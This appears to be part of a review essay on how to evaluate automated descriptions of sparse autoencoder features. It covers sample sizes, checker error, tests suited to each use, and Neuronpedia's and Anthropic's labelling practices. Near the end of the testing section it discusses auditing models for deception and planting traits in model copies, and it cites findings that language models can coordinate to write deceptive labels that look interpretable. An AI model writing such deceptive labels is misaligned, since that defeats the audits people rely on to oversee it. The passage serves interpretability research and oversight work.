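
### Sampling to find the error rate

A random sample shows how many descriptions in a set are wrong. To estimate a proportion $p$ to within $d$ at 95% confidence takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

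descriptions. With $d = 0.03$ and the least favourable value, $p = 0.5$, this gives about 1,070. The size of the set barely matters, so the same sample serves for 100,000 descriptions or ten million. If the error rate is near 10%, about 380 are enough. Kim and colleagues write that SAE studies typically inspect around a hundred features by hand, which gives a margin of up to ten points either way.

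Having experts judge 1,070 descriptions would cost a modest \$1,000 or so. Kim and colleagues' experts earned \$70 an hour and needed 45 to 56 seconds per description, so the work would take 13 to 17 hours. It would take 37 hours at the slower pace at which the team built its reference set, about two minutes per feature. EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model at \$1,300, compared with around \$200,000 for earlier methods. At that rate, writing 100,000 descriptions costs under \$90, less than a tenth of the cost of having experts judge 1,070 of them to estimate how many are right.

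The sample size calculation also assumes that people can tell a right description from a wrong one. Suppose 20% of descriptions are wrong and the checker misjudges one in ten of both the right and the wrong ones. The checker will then report about 26% as wrong, with an interval of 23% to 29% that excludes the true figure. A larger sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Kim and colleagues' experts agreed with one another only moderately to substantially, with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a description good. Non-experts may not do better. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn that checks by crowd workers can be noisy, expensive and unreliable, and propose a cheaper and more accurate procedure.

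Some precautions take little effort. Several people can judge the same descriptions, which raised accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study. Checkers can also read the activating text before the description. One of the three experts read the automatic summaries first and later had to reverse three judgements. The set they check should also include planted functions, because the checkers' errors on those would indicate how much to correct the results for the rest.

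### Matching the test to the cost of an error

When someone browses a database or searches it for a topic, a wrong label wastes a few seconds. The first test should be an automatic score that takes little compute, run on passages from across the feature's activation range mixed with ordinary text. After that, the user can type a sentence and see whether the feature fires. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site's launch post, calls this crucial for validating a researcher's understanding, because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. One of Kim and colleagues' experts asked for the same function in their interface.

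A wrong label does more harm when it suggests a hypothesis, because someone may spend days testing it. A description used this way should first pass a test on new sentences written to prove it wrong, including near misses. Two sentences, one with "minor" and one with "major", were enough to cast doubt on GPT-4's description "small or minor changes". If the claim is that the model *learned* the concept, the description should also score better than descriptions from a network with random weights.

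Hypotheses about the text are safer than hypotheses about the model. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses feature descriptions to find signs that a language model wrote a passage. It cites earlier work in which a feature labeled "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted how much attention a news story would get. Anyone can test that idea directly on news stories, and a wrong label would do little harm because the prediction would fail the test.

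Descriptions used to choose what to edit or steer need a test of effects, whatever their score on inputs. Huang and colleagues found that picking GPT-2 XL neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as picking them at random. The first test should be an interchange intervention or a steering run, compared with a random set of the same size and checked for damage to other abilities. It should include the wordings expected in use, because rewording prompts weakened the effects of Munigety's name features more than it weakened their firing.

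Testing features one at a time can still miss a problem. Kim and colleagues report a feature that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fires on "state". Both had accurate descriptions, but the first covers words that begin with "sta" with one arbitrary exception. Removing it to stop the model from recognising such words would not affect "state". The experts found this only by comparing the two features.

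A claim that a model lacks some trait is the most demanding use, because an error ends the search. Finding no label about deception among a million is evidence of absence only if the search would have found such a feature had there been one. There are several ways for it not to:

- the feature has the wrong label;
- it has no usable label, like the noisy features in Kim and colleagues' study;
- the SAE never gave the concept a feature of its own, as Korznikov and colleagues found for most rare directions in artificial data.

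Testing a single description doesn't cover these cases. The method must first pass a test on copies of the model that experimenters have trained to have the trait. If it finds the trait in all 20 of 20 copies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that planted traits are as easy to find as natural ones, but Szablewski and colleagues found that ease of detection depends strongly on how experimenters train the trait in.

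The describer also needs to be trustworthy. Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels that look interpretable. This risk matters little when someone is browsing descriptions, but a great deal in an audit.

### How Neuronpedia and Anthropic qualified their labels

Neuronpedia publishes descriptions on the largest scale. As of January 2026, it had posted many of the automatic labels for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's interpretability release for its Gemma 3 models, and was still finishing others. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists a November 9, 2026 post advertising 8.6 million neurons for nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

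In May 2025 Neuronpedia also revised the prompt it uses to write labels, which it had adapted from Bills and colleagues. The new version, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, shows the describer the tokens that the feature promotes most and tells it to leave out phrases like "phrases related to". The promoted tokens give the describer evidence about the feature's effects, which helped most in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output tests. Leaving out the stock phrases removes wording that Huang and colleagues had criticized, though the shorter label can be just as vague.

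Another method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, tries to reproduce the labelling that Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. The describer sees 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. Attribution graphs are diagrams of how features lead a model to one particular output, and according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), they reveal the model's steps only partially.

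When a conclusion rests on a few features, people still interpret them by hand. The LessWrong post describes how researchers build a graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They read each feature's activating text, label it by hand and group related features to see whether the model works out "Texas" before answering "Austin". According to the post, this process uses no label scores. That seems reasonable for a graph small enough to read, but it can't extend to a million features.

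Lin and Chanin (2026) of Neuronpedia write in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that automated descriptions depend on many "vibes-based" choices, such as the wording of the prompt and the data the describer sees, and that scoring descriptions costs even more than writing them. They also tried natural language autoencoders on SAE features, which the method was not designed for. The method produced passable labels for some features, and they say they have no idea why.

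Lin and Chanin then used the same models to score ordinary labels. One method, which turns the label back into an activation vector and compares it with the feature's direction, almost always gave very bad scores. Two others, which compare the label with the verbaliser's description of the feature, worked somewhat better. But two descriptions can agree and both be wrong, so these scores don't measure accuracy. Lin and Chanin ask readers to contribute reliable benchmarks that are hard to game.

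Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* relies on reconstruction because it has no direct way to check whether an explanation is accurate, since nobody knows what an activation encodes. Planting known content in the activations would directly test for the invented details that reconstruction misses.

### Leads, vague sentences and better agents

Many researchers treat descriptions as leads, and the evidence supports this view best. Even Huang and colleagues, who found that descriptions did poorly in their tests, say that they can help people explore hypotheses about what a model computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the view on more general grounds. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which is good to the extent that it helps people predict or control what the network does. By that standard, a description can be good enough for browsing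 but not for editing, and there is no need to settle whether it is the one true account. Several incompatible accounts may fit the same evidence, and the chance of finding a false one that fits grows with the number of candidates. In practice, though, a lead is useful only if someone follows it up, and people will check very few of the descriptions in a large set.

Huang and colleagues also consider ordinary language too vague and ambiguous to guide technical decisions, and prefer something like a programming language. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether one of GPT-4's descriptions, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", predicts a response to 1995. The objection is strong when a decision depends on such a case. It is weaker as an explanation of why descriptions fail, because descriptions in Boggust and colleagues' formal language were about as accurate as those in English,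 though a precise rule is easier to refute.

The third position is that better agents will close the gap. Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that more capable describers scored higher. Han and colleagues argue that single-pass describers fail because they never test their answers. Han and colleagues' own agent roughly doubled the share of new sentences that made a feature fire. This optimism seems justified for claims about when a feature fires.

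There is less reason to trust claims about effects. When He and colleagues compared describers, a far stronger model was much better at describing inputs but hardly better at describing outputs. Agents could do better if they could steer the model while they investigate, which the agents in Tan and colleagues' benchmark could not do. But some of those agents also misread their own well-designed experiments, and running more experiments won't fix that.

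The experts in Kim and colleagues' study attributed most failures to the features rather than the describer. If they are right, a better describer would mainly be better at detecting when a feature has no pattern. It could then label those features "no clear function", which would remove many of the wrong labels. Improving the features themselves would require training better SAEs or finding better units to describe.
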